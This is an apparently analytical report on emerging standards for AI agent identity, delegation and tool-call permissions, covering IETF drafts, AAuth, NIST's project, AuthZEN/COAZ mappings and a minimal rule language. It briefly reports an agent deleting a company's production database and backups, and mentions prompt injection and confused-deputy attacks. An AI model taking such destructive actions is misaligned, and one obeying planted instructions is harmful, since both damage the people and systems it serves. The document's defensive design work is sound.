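The IETF's OAuth working group maintains the protocol behind MCP's sign-in procedure, so people with ideas about agents tend to bring them there. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but it has no official standing until a working group adopts it. On 1 June 2026 the OAuth group met online to discuss the drafts about agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, who co-wrote some of the group's existing work, had asked Claude to find every submission about agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months.

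Many of the drafts overlapped. Seven proposed ways to delegate authority, and Fletcher asked whether the group should try to combine them. Several authors had chosen the acronym AIP for different protocols. Bjorn Hjelm, another participant, complained that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem, and that two other IETF groups were having the same conversation. Fletcher thought that anyone who wanted to follow all the work would have to track about six working groups. He also wondered how many of the drafts described something in use and how many were generated by AI.

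Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, said that documents the group had already adopted would come first, and that new drafts would need to be discussed on the mailing list and have people who intended to deploy them. Paul Carleton said that MCP, which also receives a large number of proposals, has its maintainers publish a list of priorities, and a proposal doesn't advance unless a maintainer sponsors it. That is quicker than the IETF's process, but it lets a few maintainers decide which problems are important.

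At the same time, the group was revising its charter, the document that sets its tasks. The draft that the IETF (2026) circulated in May adds an item called "Complex Delegation", which covers new mechanisms or extensions for agents that work on behalf of users, including across several organisations. Comments on the ballot, in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), were friendly. Two of the IETF's area directors welcomed the item, and a third, Mohamed Boucadair, asked whether the group would also explain how to apply existing OAuth to agents. The page now shows the charter as version 06. The IETF gives whole numbers to approved charters, so the revision has presumably passed.

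The draft charter sets no deadline for the agent work. Its three milestones concern digital credentials, OAuth 2.1 and Transaction Tokens, short-lived tokens that tie a caller's authority to one transaction as it passes between services. The charter also doesn't mention tools, scope names or the format of rules. The OAuth group's work therefore covers individual tool calls only to the extent that each service's scopes do.

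### Reusing existing standards

A neighbouring group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on how pieces of running software prove their identity to each other. By 9 September 2026 it had adopted one agent draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved its contents. The draft's six authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

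AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, a model of the parts that an organisation needs and not a product. In the July version, the last before adoption, the parts work together roughly as follows:

1. The organisation assigns each agent exactly one identifier, for example `spiffe://example.com/coding-agent`.
2. A provisioning service checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues a short-lived credential that proves the agent controls that identifier.
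3. The agent uses the credential to obtain an OAuth token. The token names the agent in one field and, if the agent is working for someone, that user in another.
4. The service that receives the token applies its own policy.
5. The systems involved keep a log of the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time.

The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can't trick the model into revealing them.

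This would deal with the impersonation risk in agent-mcp-gateway. The draft also puts the agent in OAuth's existing field for the client, which is one answer to the complaint by Chen and colleagues that OAuth has no field for agents. Fletcher thinks the existing fields are not enough, and told the June meeting that agents need a more capable way to represent delegation.

Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy model and its file format out of the draft's scope and advise against standardising either within this specification, because policies depend so heavily on each organisation's risks and regulators. That is a good reason to let each organisation set its own rules, but a weaker reason not to standardise the language for writing them, since XACML gave companies a common language and still let each one decide who could do what. The exclusion may be wise anyway, since too broad a task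 seems to have hurt the POSIX group.

Kasselman and colleagues ask that any format an organisation picks support consistent evaluation across all components. A company can arrange that among its own systems, but when its agent calls a tool at another company, the two companies may use different rule languages, and the draft includes no method for reconciling them.

### AAuth, a new protocol

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now thinks OAuth is the wrong foundation for agents. His alternative, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), had reached its tenth revision by August but is still an individual proposal without a working group.

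Hardt's main complaint is about identity. Under OAuth, each authorization server issues its own identifier to each client, so GitHub doesn't recognize an identifier issued by Google. That was tolerable when developers could register by hand with every service their program would use, but agents find services while running. The identity systems that WIMSE builds on provide proof of identity without shared passwords, but he argues that they operate inside a single company's domain of trust. He also points out that agents need decisions mid-task, long after the user has left.

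In AAuth every running copy of an agent has its own identifier and signing key, and it signs every request. A thief who copies a token can't use it without the key. A service can then choose among four arrangements:

- It decides on the agent's identity alone, much as it might have used an API key.
- It runs its own sign-in or consent procedure.
- It relies on a "person server", which represents the user, to confirm who the user is and what they agreed to, and then applies its own policy.
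- It hands the decision to an access server of its own, which deals directly with the person server.

AAuth comes closer to controlling individual tool calls than the other protocol work. An agent can ask the person server for permission to use a tool, even if no outside service is involved, and the person server keeps a record. The agent can also propose a "mission", a description in ordinary language of what it intends to do. The person server then evaluates later requests against the mission. Hardt intends missions for decisions that can't be written as rules in advance.

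This has limits as a permission system. If no outside service is involved, the agent's own software has to request permission and obey the answer, so the control is only as reliable as that software. A person or another AI may also make the judgement about a mission, and two person servers could easily reach different decisions on the same request. AAuth standardises how the parties communicate but lets each set its own policy.

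### Which side has the better case?

Kasselman and colleagues want to reuse existing standards because they see developers solving agent identity in isolation, often unaware that a solution exists. This leads to duplicated work and products that don't work together. Some of their employers also sell identity products built on the existing standards, so those companies have an installed base to protect. Hardt, who designed the new protocol, has an opposing interest.

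His point about identifiers is weaker for MCP than for OAuth in general, because MCP's client metadata documents work without prior registration. The AIMS draft also includes these documents. But they normally identify a program, whereas AAuth gives each running copy its own key.

The main question is how agents get permission across organisations that don't know each other. The AIMS draft describes how an agent can exchange a token from one company's authorization server for a token from another's, which works if the second company trusts the first. Large companies and their suppliers can set up that trust, but a shopper's agent visiting an unfamiliar website doesn't have it. AAuth looks most useful for agents in that position.

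Hardt stresses that each party can adopt AAuth without waiting for the others. Each can install it alone, but a signature protects nobody until the service at the other end checks it, so the first adopters gain little. In June he counted three deployments, with four more on the way. By comparison, the survey by Zhou and colleagues implies that about 2,400 public MCP servers already used OAuth.

Both sides could be right on different timescales. Kasselman told the June meeting that some work should help people with existing OAuth systems now, while replacing the infrastructure might take nearly a decade. Shekh-Yusef was willing to discuss AAuth within the OAuth group and decide later whether it needed a group of its own.

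### NIST's project

The cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds working examples from products anyone can buy and publishes guides to them, but NIST is not writing a protocol. The centre's project on agents began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions. One is how to give an agent only the privileges it needs when nobody can fully predict what those will be. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

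The paper lists six technologies under consideration: MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE (the system behind the sample identifier above), SCIM (which creates and removes accounts across systems) and Next Generation Access Control. Only the last is a standard for expressing policies. It represents users, objects, their attributes and the policies as a single graph. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents because it supports delegation and can update policies in response to events. If NIST used it in a demonstration, companies would have a public example of tool permissions in an existing standard, though XACML's history suggests they still might not adopt it.

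The project at first focused on agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agent and much of what it accesses, and left out agents from untrusted outside sources. That made the work more manageable but postponed the case Hardt designed AAuth for.

Two of the people who wrote the paper drew on the responses in an August NIST post, *Back to the Future*. They see current identity standards as the foundation, but one that will need to evolve, and warn companies against shortcuts such as letting agents log in with a user's password. For finer control than scopes allow, they point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client specify in detail the access it is requesting. They admit that consumer services are harder, since a shop may struggle even to tell whether it is dealing with a customer or an agent using that customer's password.

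On 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post setting out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

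The tenets now cover consumers as well as companies. They apply to every tool call, because a decision about access should be deterministic and not left to the model's judgement. But they are principles, and a vendor could follow them with almost any rule format in use. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets.

The project's final product will be a practice guide with architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory. Companies can ignore it unless large buyers require it in their contracts. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, head of security at the security company Trellix, said the government's efforts were "barely starting". That is fair if judged by finished guidance, since the project has so far produced only a concept paper and blog posts.

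### Industry groups and other governments

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a group on AI and identity whose members come from technology companies, banks and security vendors. In its March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that people expect fine-grained control of agents from access systems that are "still maturing". The foundation also publishes AuthZEN, a standard format that a gateway can use to request a decision from a policy system. Also in March, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), its guidance on securing agents' identities and access. The guidance sets out principles and design patterns rather than a protocol.

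Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for AI agents in January. *Three Independent Bodies, One Architecture* (Dumbris, 2026) describes it as the first from any national government. Under the framework, organisations should limit agents to approved services and establish who is accountable when one agent passes work to another.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The OAuth charter mentions the EU's Digital Identity Wallet, but only so that both use compatible formats for credentials. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a general framework for AI safety in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. These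 standards and frameworks could lead a company to control its agents more carefully, but they work at the level of the organisation, and a gateway could not use them to decide whether to allow a particular call.

### What each effort settles

The table compares the five efforts closest to a working technical standard. "Request format" means how a gateway or an agent requests a decision from another system.

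| Effort | Identity | Delegation | Request format | Permission vocabulary | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth group | client programs | user to client, with more planned for agents | for tokens only | no | no |
| AIMS draft | yes, one identifier per agent | reuses OAuth | no | no, and rule formats are out of scope | lists what to record |
| AAuth | yes, for each running copy | yes, through the person server | its own | no | through the person server |
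| NIST project | principles | principles | considers existing ones | no | principles |
| AuthZEN | no | no | yes | no | no |

Identity has the most competing proposals. AIMS and AAuth offer different identifiers, and the various AIP drafts offer more. An organisation could support two of these for a while, as many websites accept several kinds of sign-in, but its logs and rules would then have two names for the same agent. Audit has too few proposals. Kasselman and colleagues list the facts that a log must contain but don't give them a common format, and Fletcher called audit a gap. One of the 32 drafts tries to fill it by combining about ten existing or draft specifications.

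Suppose a company's coding agent tries to delete a branch on a partner's server. The AIMS draft lets the agent prove its identity, and an OAuth token can identify the employee the agent works for. If the partner trusts the company's authorization server, the agent can exchange that token for one the partner will accept. The partner's gateway can then send its policy system an authorization request in AuthZEN's format and log the decision.

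So far the standards fit together, but the partner's administrator still has to write the rule that decides whether to allow the call, without shared tool names, scope names or conflict rules.

That missing part can matter more than the rest. In May, according to IT Brew, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. If so, better identity and logging would have shown which agent was responsible, but only a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion.

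### Have independent bodies converged on one architecture?

Dumbris argued in May 2026 that three independent bodies had arrived at the same design within four months: Singapore's authority, the research firm Forrester, and OWASP. OWASP is an open community of security specialists that publishes a list of the top ten risks in MCP and also has an Agent Control Standard. In the design Dumbris describes, a newly installed MCP server stays in quarantine, and no agent can call its tools until an administrator approves it.

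The article appeared on the website of MCPProxy, a gateway that already worked this way. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but the match between the three documents and the product depends heavily on how Dumbris reads them. The passage from Singapore's framework is a short phrase about "controlling access to whitelisted services", and OWASP warns about unreviewed servers. A quarantine would satisfy both.

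Forrester's stricter principle is that an agent should have only the capabilities its current task requires, with no access left over between tasks. In the quarantine design, by contrast, an administrator's approval lasts until someone withdraws it. Suppose an administrator has approved GitHub's server, and an agent whose task is to summarise a pull request tries to merge it. A list of approved servers would allow the call and Forrester's principle would block it, so the two are different architectures.

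The bodies are also less independent than they look. Dumbris reports that they did not coordinate and cite no common draft, which may well be true. But refusing access by default is a decades-old security principle, as the article itself points out, and the three groups of specialists applying it to a new technology drew on the same training rather than each discovering it separately. Forrester, OWASP's risk list and Singapore's framework share that principle, but none of them specifies anything that would let two products exchange rules, so they have not converged on an architecture.

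The IETF and NIST, which Dumbris's argument leaves out, provide better evidence. The AIMS draft and NIST's project both build on OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. Both give each agent its own identity, favour short-lived credentials and call for logs that reveal tampering. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a separate list of practices that NIST and two US security agencies issued on 16 October for organisations that train or test agents. The list calls for least privilege and a monitored gateway for network traffic. These efforts converge on architecture, and the AIMS draft and NIST's project also converge on the format of identities and tokens, because they name the same specifications.

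The bodies did not reach this agreement independently, since NIST asked the industry for comments and its staff follow the IETF's drafts. That helps compatibility, because bodies that adopt the same token specification will use the same field names, which they would not do if they had only settled separately on least privilege. The agreement is still incomplete, because Hardt rejects the others' shared foundation in AAuth. On the third level, convergence of meaning, there is no evidence either way for tool permissions, because none of these bodies has yet proposed a common set of rules for the others to accept or reject.

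## What would a standard permission rule have to say?

A permission rule allows or forbids a party to take a particular action on a particular thing. A standard would have to define each of those parts and specify whether to allow the action when no rule applies or when two rules conflict.

### Who is making the call?

Suppose Alice, who works in customer support, asks an agent to look up a customer's record. The lookup could count as Alice's, the agent's, or that of the specific copy of the agent then running. Surapani and colleagues add other parties whose authority may matter, such as the organisation that deploys the agent, which can forbid things that Alice could do herself.

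A rule about Alice alone is the easiest to adopt, because her employer already has permissions for her. But her agent then gets all of them, and the service can't treat Alice and the agent differently. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Charlie's agent downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription to an academic database. The database flags the downloads as a possible attack and locks the account, which shuts out Charlie as well as his agent. In a second version, the database adds its own AI summariser. Charlie may trust only the summariser or only his outside agent with his saved papers, so a single permission for all AI would not match his wishes either.

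A rule that covers only what the agent may do leaves a different security gap. If a support team shares an agent that may read salary records, a trainee can ask it for salaries she couldn't look up herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something the person asking has no right to do.

Rules about a single running copy of an agent are the hardest to write, because the copy may exist for only a few minutes and nobody knows its identifier in advance. The identifier is more useful for keeping logs and for shutting down one copy that misbehaves.

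The safest choice is to allow a call only if both the user and the agent may make it. Every call then needs proof of two identities. The rules also need a value for "no user", because some agents run on a schedule. If one product applies an "any user" rule to these calls and another doesn't, the two may give different results for every scheduled job.

### Which verbs should rules use?

An MCP server for a database may offer a single tool, `query`, which runs any statement in the database language SQL. `SELECT name FROM customers` reads customers' names, while `DROP TABLE customers` deletes the whole table. A rule that refers only to the tool's name treats them alike. The same problem arises with a tool that runs shell commands, because `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them.

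SynapBus proposed five verbs that every MCP server would support: `invoke` (call a tool), `read` (access a resource), `write` (modify a resource), `subscribe` (receive notifications) and `delegate` (grant one agent's permissions to another). SynapBus wanted a base model small enough that any server could implement it "in an afternoon".

Permission to `invoke` the `query` tool covers both SQL statements. A gateway could also require `read` or `write`, but the proposal doesn't specify how to determine which one a statement needs. It is also unclear whether a tool that edits a file needs `invoke`, `write` or both. No verb covers deletion, so permission to add a customer also allows an agent to drop the table.

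With free-form scopes, the server's developer could require `sales.read` for the first statement and `sales.admin` for the second. The server is well suited to telling them apart because it handles the database's dialect of SQL. The drawback is that every server has its own set of scope names. SynapBus warned that an agent connected to ten servers with twenty tools each could need hundreds of scopes. Chen and colleagues expect a consent screen with thousands of scopes for a home with hundreds of devices.

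OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) replace the labels with structured data. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of JSON objects. One for the sales database might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "sales_database",
  "locations": ["https://db.example.com/"],
  "actions": ["read", "delete"],
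  "datatypes": ["customers", "orders"]
}
```

Under IETF's *RFC 9396* (2023), the published standard, an object requests every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists the actions "read" and "delete" and the data types "customers" and "orders" requests four permissions, including permission to delete customers. A client that wanted only to read customers and delete orders would have to send two objects. An API can also define its own fields, such as the amount of 123.50 euros in a payment example from a late draft (IETF, 2022).

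RAR standardizes the format of a permission request but little of its content. Each object must have a `type`, but each API decides what its own types may contain, and no API has to use the common fields. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that RAR has no standard way to describe a type to a client, so the client and server must agree on it beforehand. The draft proposes descriptions that clients could look up, which would help agents that discover servers while running. The server would still have to check each SQL statement, because the client requests its permissions before the agent has written the SQL.

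| Vocabulary | Can it separate `SELECT` from `DROP TABLE`? | Who defines the words |
|---|---|---|
| SynapBus's five verbs | only if something classifies each statement | the standard |
| Free-form scopes | yes, if the server requires different scopes | each authorization server |
| Rich Authorization Requests | yes, if the API defines suitable actions and checks them | each API |

Checking the text of a command will never be fully reliable. A `SELECT` statement can call a stored function that deletes rows, and a shell command can run a script that the gateway never sees. As with pushes to feature branches, a narrower tool is a better fix. The server could offer `read_query` and run its statements through a database account that can only read, so that the database enforces the limit in the tool's name. For tools that run arbitrary commands, a standard could add a verb such as `execute` and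 specify that permission to read never includes it. Administrators would have to block some harmless queries until servers offered narrower tools.

### How should a rule identify the thing affected?

A rule can check a call's arguments directly, as agentgateway's branch rule does, or it can refer to a resource that the gateway works out from the arguments, as in Wombat. Direct checks need no preparation, but each one fits a single tool. If the argument is named `branch` on one server and `ref` on another, the owner needs two rules. A rule that uses a resource name works for every tool that affects that resource, but someone has to write and maintain the conversion from arguments to resource names.

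Both methods run into the problem that one thing can have several names. In Git, `main` and `refs/heads/main` can refer to the same branch. On a file server, `/reports/../payroll/june.csv` is a file in the payroll folder, but a gateway that checks only the start of the path would allow it under a rule for `/reports/`. A standard would have to define one form of name for each thing and require gateways to convert names to that form before applying any rule.

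When it isn't clear from a call what it will affect, the conversion should name the largest thing the call could affect, which for the `query` tool is the whole database. The gateway also needs access to the entire call. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, warns that a gateway may pass only part of a request to the decision point, so the decision may not account for the rest. Baran writes for Cerbos, which sells a policy engine.

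### Who may classify a tool as harmless?

A rule such as "allow all read-only tools" would save administrators from listing tools one by one. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives four of them:

| Annotation | Question | Answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | no |
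| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can it destroy things as well as add them? | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | yes |

A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. But the annotations describe the tool as a whole, so an honest developer has to mark `query` as destructive, and a client that follows the annotation will warn the user even before a harmless `SELECT`. A group of MCP contributors has yet to settle whether to let annotations change between calls, according to the Model Context Protocol's page about the group. Even honest developers may disagree about `openWorldHint`, because "outside" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

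The harder problem is that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint and leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. Most clients trust any server the user has installed.

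A client can trust some annotations more than others. A dishonest developer gains by marking a dangerous tool as harmless, but gains little from the reverse. A gateway can therefore accept any annotation that adds checks, and ignore one that reduces them if it comes from an unknown server. The drawback is that people who see too many warnings start to approve them without reading.

The organisation that deploys the agent could classify the tools itself. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which the organisation labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical, then avoids giving an agent both colours at once. An organisation knows its own risks better than an outside developer does, but somebody has to label every tool and data source, which Kellogg calls a chore and prefers to automate.

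An outside catalogue could do that work once for many customers. PolicyLayer, which sells policy controls for MCP, says it has classified more than 18,000 tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas. But the server's developer supplies all three, so a misleading description could lead the catalogue, as well as the client, to misclassify a tool.

If a standard lets each organisation choose its classifier, each classification should include the name of whoever made it. The rule "allow all read-only tools" will permit different calls in a gateway that uses developers' classifications and one that uses a catalogue's, and without that name neither owner will know why.

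### What if no rule applies, or several do?

SynapBus calls denial by default "not negotiable" for agents. This blocks harmless new tools until somebody adds a rule, but allowing tools by default would let in dangerous ones. PolicyLayer publishes a suggested policy for a server that can transfer cryptocurrency. The policy denies the tool `transfer_native`, but its default is "allow", so any transfer tool the server added later would work immediately. The file includes a comment explaining how to change the default.

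A standard also has to specify what a gateway does when it can't evaluate a rule. If the gateway skips the rule, a missing argument can disable a denial, as with agentgateway's branch rule. Denying the whole call avoids this but causes more calls to fail.

A standard would have to specify which rule wins in a conflict, and the earlier example of the deletion tools had three options. If denials win, the order of the rules makes no difference, so two teams can combine their files without changing what either file forbids, but owners must write any exception into the denial itself. "First match wins" allows exceptions, but whoever combines two files must decide which goes first. "Most specific wins" can end in a tie, as with `get_*` and `*_user`, and ties become more common when rules have several parts. Suppose one rule allows the agent `coder` to use every tool and another denies `delete_repo`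 to every agent. When `coder` calls `delete_repo`, one rule is more specific about the agent and the other about the tool. A standard would have to rank the parts arbitrarily to choose between them.

The simplest solution is probably to let denials override permissions and allow each denial to list its own exceptions. Users of products that resolve conflicts differently, such as AgentGate, would have to rewrite some of their files.

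### What happens when a server changes its tools?

A rule can stop working properly without anyone editing it, because the server's developer controls the tools that it refers to:

| Change | Rule that allows the tool | Rule that denies the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The developer renames the tool | the tool stops working | the tool becomes available if another rule allows it |
| The developer adds a similar tool under a new name | does not cover the new tool | does not cover the new tool |
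| The tool keeps its name but does more | also allows the new behaviour | still blocks the tool |
| The developer renames an argument that the rule checks | blocks the call if the gateway skips the rule | fails to block the call if the gateway skips the rule |

Baran recommends denying a tool call when an argument is missing, but points out that a denial is still an outage. Developers should therefore version and review tool schemas as carefully as they would a public API.

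The most dangerous change is one that lets a tool do more under the same name, because it causes no error. A gateway could store a fingerprint of the tool's description and schema when an administrator approves it, and suspend the permission if the fingerprint changes. This would also suspend the permission whenever a developer corrected a spelling mistake in the description. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a narrower plan, to alert the owner if a tool's declared status changes from read-only to destructive, or the reverse. Neither method can detect a change to the tool's code if the developer leaves its description alone.

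The July 2026 revision of MCP makes comparisons a little easier because a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also lets clients keep a copy of the list, so a client may not detect a new or renamed tool until its copy expires.

### AuthZEN and a request for one decision

AuthZEN's Authorization API, which the OpenID Foundation approved as a final specification in January 2026, standardises the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) requires each request to specify a subject (whoever wants access), an action (what they want to do) and a resource (what they want to do it to). A request can also include context, such as the time of day.

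Suppose Alice's coding agent asks to delete a branch. A gateway could send this request:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com" },
  "action":   { "name": "delete_branch" },
  "resource": { "type": "branch", "id": "acme/shop/feature/login" },
  "context":  { "agent": "https://agents.example.com/coder" }
}
```

The decision point applies its policy and might reply:

```json
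{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "Only repository owners may delete branches" }
}
```

The gateway must then block the call. The `decision` field is required and can only be true or false. If an error prevents the decision point from evaluating a request in a batch, the decision for that request is false.

The gateway still has to turn a tool call into such a request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose that the server publish instructions for this, which they call a COAZ mapping, in its list of tools. For the example above, the mapping could be:

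```json
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "resource": [{ "type": "'branch'",
                 "id": "params.arguments.repo + '/' + params.arguments.branch" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id" }]
}
```

The gateway takes the user and the agent from the access token and the branch from the call's arguments. The mapping doesn't specify an action, so the gateway uses the tool's name as the action. If the call leaves out the branch, the gateway can't complete the request and must refuse to run the tool. This example identifies the agent by its client program, so two agents that share a client would have the same identity under the policy.

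One call can also require several decisions. Copying a file requires permission to read the original and to write at the destination, so the gateway requests both decisions together and allows the copy only if both are true. AuthZEN has an option to stop at the first true decision, but a gateway that used it here might never check whether the agent may write.

*Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two new drafts in July 2026. They include a fixed mapping for each kind of MCP message, which a tool can replace with its own. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists both as working drafts, so they could still change.

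A mapping raises the same question of trust as an annotation. A dishonest server could map `delete_branch` to the action `read`, and the request would still be valid. According to Baran, the newer MCP draft therefore treats everything a server or client declares as untrusted, except the user's verified identity, and forbids policies from granting privileges based on untrusted declarations.

AuthZEN also has search functions that can list the actions a subject may take. These could support SynapBus's suggestion that an agent be able to find out what it may do before it plans a task. Baran explains that hiding a forbidden tool keeps the model from making plans that rely on it, but only a check on each call can stop an agent that ignores the list.

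### The same request format can produce different decisions

Julio Auto De Medeiros, an engineer at Bloomberg, showed how this can happen with a tool called `get_file`. In Auto De Medeiros (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, a server receives one call for `bucket/secret.txt` and can put either of two questions to its decision point:

| | Action | Resource | Where the file's name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
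| Question about the tool | `call_MCP_tool` | `tool:get_file` | in the context |
| Question about the file | `read_object` | `object:bucket/secret.txt` | in the resource |

Both questions fit AuthZEN's format. Suppose the policy's only rule allows Alice to perform `read_object` on that file. The decision point returns true for the question about the file and, if it denies by default, false for the question about the tool. Auto De Medeiros expects more companies to ask about the file, because most MCP tools sit in front of systems that already have permissions for their files and records. He accepts that some companies may need to ask both questions.

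Other members of the group wanted to settle these mappings before deciding how servers should publish them. On the group's mailing list, Tulshibagwale (2026) pointed to the default, which uses the tool's name as the action. Every gateway then maps a given tool to the same action, but if one server calls its tool `delete_branch` and another calls it `remove_branch`, an administrator still needs a rule for each.

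Mappings can also contain judgements that belong in a policy. In an example by Tulshibagwale and Olivier, a tool for bank transfers labels the account as highly sensitive if the amount is above 10,000. The server's developer has chosen that threshold, and an administrator whose policy refers only to "high" sensitivity may not know it.

Two decision points can disagree on identical requests because Gazitt and colleagues deliberately leave the policy language out of the specification. One may apply the first matching rule, while the other denies a request if any matching rule denies it. Gateways can also treat the same reply differently. If a decision of true comes with extra information that a gateway can't interpret, the gateway may reject the call but doesn't have to.

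This flexibility made AuthZEN easier to finish and lets companies keep their existing policy engines. But each organisation or industry has to agree on its own vocabulary. The Dutch government's version, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, calls for documentation of the information each implementation uses.

### A minimal rule and its tests

A standard could define a very small rule language, include test cases with the required decision for each, and let vendors add their own features separately. In the sketch below, a rule has a decision and five patterns, one each for the user, agent, server, tool and resource. A pattern is either an exact value or a prefix followed by `*`. A rule can also list exceptions to its tool pattern.

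```text
covers(pattern, value):
    if pattern ends with "*":
        return value starts with (pattern without its final "*")
    return value == pattern

applies(rule, call):
    for field in [user, agent, server, tool, resource]:
        if not covers(rule[field], call[field]):  return false
    for pattern in rule.exceptions:
        if covers(pattern, call.tool):            return false
    return true

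decide(rules, call):
    if call lacks any of the five fields:   return DENY
    if any "deny" rule applies to call:     return DENY
    if any "allow" rule applies to call:    return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

If an agent works without a user, the user field contains `none`. The language refers to tools by name because a rule about "read-only tools" would first require agreement on who classifies tools. It has no spending or time limits.

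Consider these three rules for a server called `github`:

| Rule | Decision | User | Agent | Tool | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allow | `person:*` | `coder` | `*` | `acme/shop/*` |
| B | deny | `*` | `*` | `delete_*`, except `delete_branch` | `*` |
| C | deny | `*` | `*` | `push_files` | `acme/shop/main` |

Any two implementations would have to return the following decisions for calls by `coder`:

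| User | Tool | Resource | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `person:alice` | `push_files` | `acme/shop/feature/login` | allow | only A applies |
| `person:alice` | `push_files` | `acme/shop/main` | deny | C outranks A |
| `person:alice` | `delete_file` | `acme/shop/feature/login` | deny | B outranks A |
| `person:alice` | `delete_branch` | `acme/shop/feature/login` | allow | B has an exception for this tool |
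| `person:alice` | `push_files` | `acme/shop-admin/main` | deny | no rule applies |
| `none` | `push_files` | `acme/shop/feature/login` | deny | A requires a person |
| `person:alice` | `push_files` | missing | deny | the call is incomplete |
| `person:alice` | `delete_branch` | `acme/shop/main` | allow | C covers only `push_files` |

The call at the top would reveal a common difference between products. In many systems for matching file paths, `*` stops at a slash, so `acme/shop/*` would not cover `acme/shop/feature/login`. The call at the bottom lets Alice's agent delete the main branch, which the owner probably didn't intend. Two products that both allow it have converged on what the rule means, but both carry out the owner's mistake.

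The tests should also cover how requests and rule files are read. A push to `main` and a push to `refs/heads/main` must both produce the resource `acme/shop/main`, or an agent could get past rule C by using the longer name. Reversing the order of the rules must not change any decision. If a file contains a field the gateway doesn't recognise, such as one vendor's time limit, the gateway should reject the whole file, because ignoring that limit would make a permission meant for office hours apply at night too.

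MCP already has tests of this kind for its software libraries. According to the MCP project, its Ruby library passes all of them for both scored versions of the specification. Permission tests could work the same way, with each test specifying the rules, the original tool call, the token's contents and the required decision.

Products that pass every published test may still disagree about a case the tests don't cover. A program could look for such cases by generating thousands of random rules and calls, running them through two products, and reporting every difference. Each difference would point to either a bug in one product or an ambiguity in the standard.

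## How should a standard handle delegation, approval, revocation and data flow?

The small rule language above decides each call separately, which isn't enough when one agent passes work to another, when somebody withdraws a permission halfway through a task, or when two calls that are harmless alone together leak data. A standard could cover these cases in a core that every product must implement, or in optional extensions.

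### From a user to a second agent

Suppose Alice, the customer support worker, asks an agent to find out why a customer paid twice. This agent, the planner, hands the search for invoices to a second agent that specialises in billing. Each needs less authority than whoever gave it the work:

| Who | What they may do in this task |
|---|---|
| Alice | read all records and invoices, and issue refunds |
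| Planner | read all records and invoices, and draft refunds |
| Billing agent | read the invoices of customer 4821 |

Each party can pass on only permissions that it has. If every step follows this rule, even a chain of twenty agents cannot end up with a permission that Alice lacked. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) makes this rule a fixed condition that the authorization service enforces.

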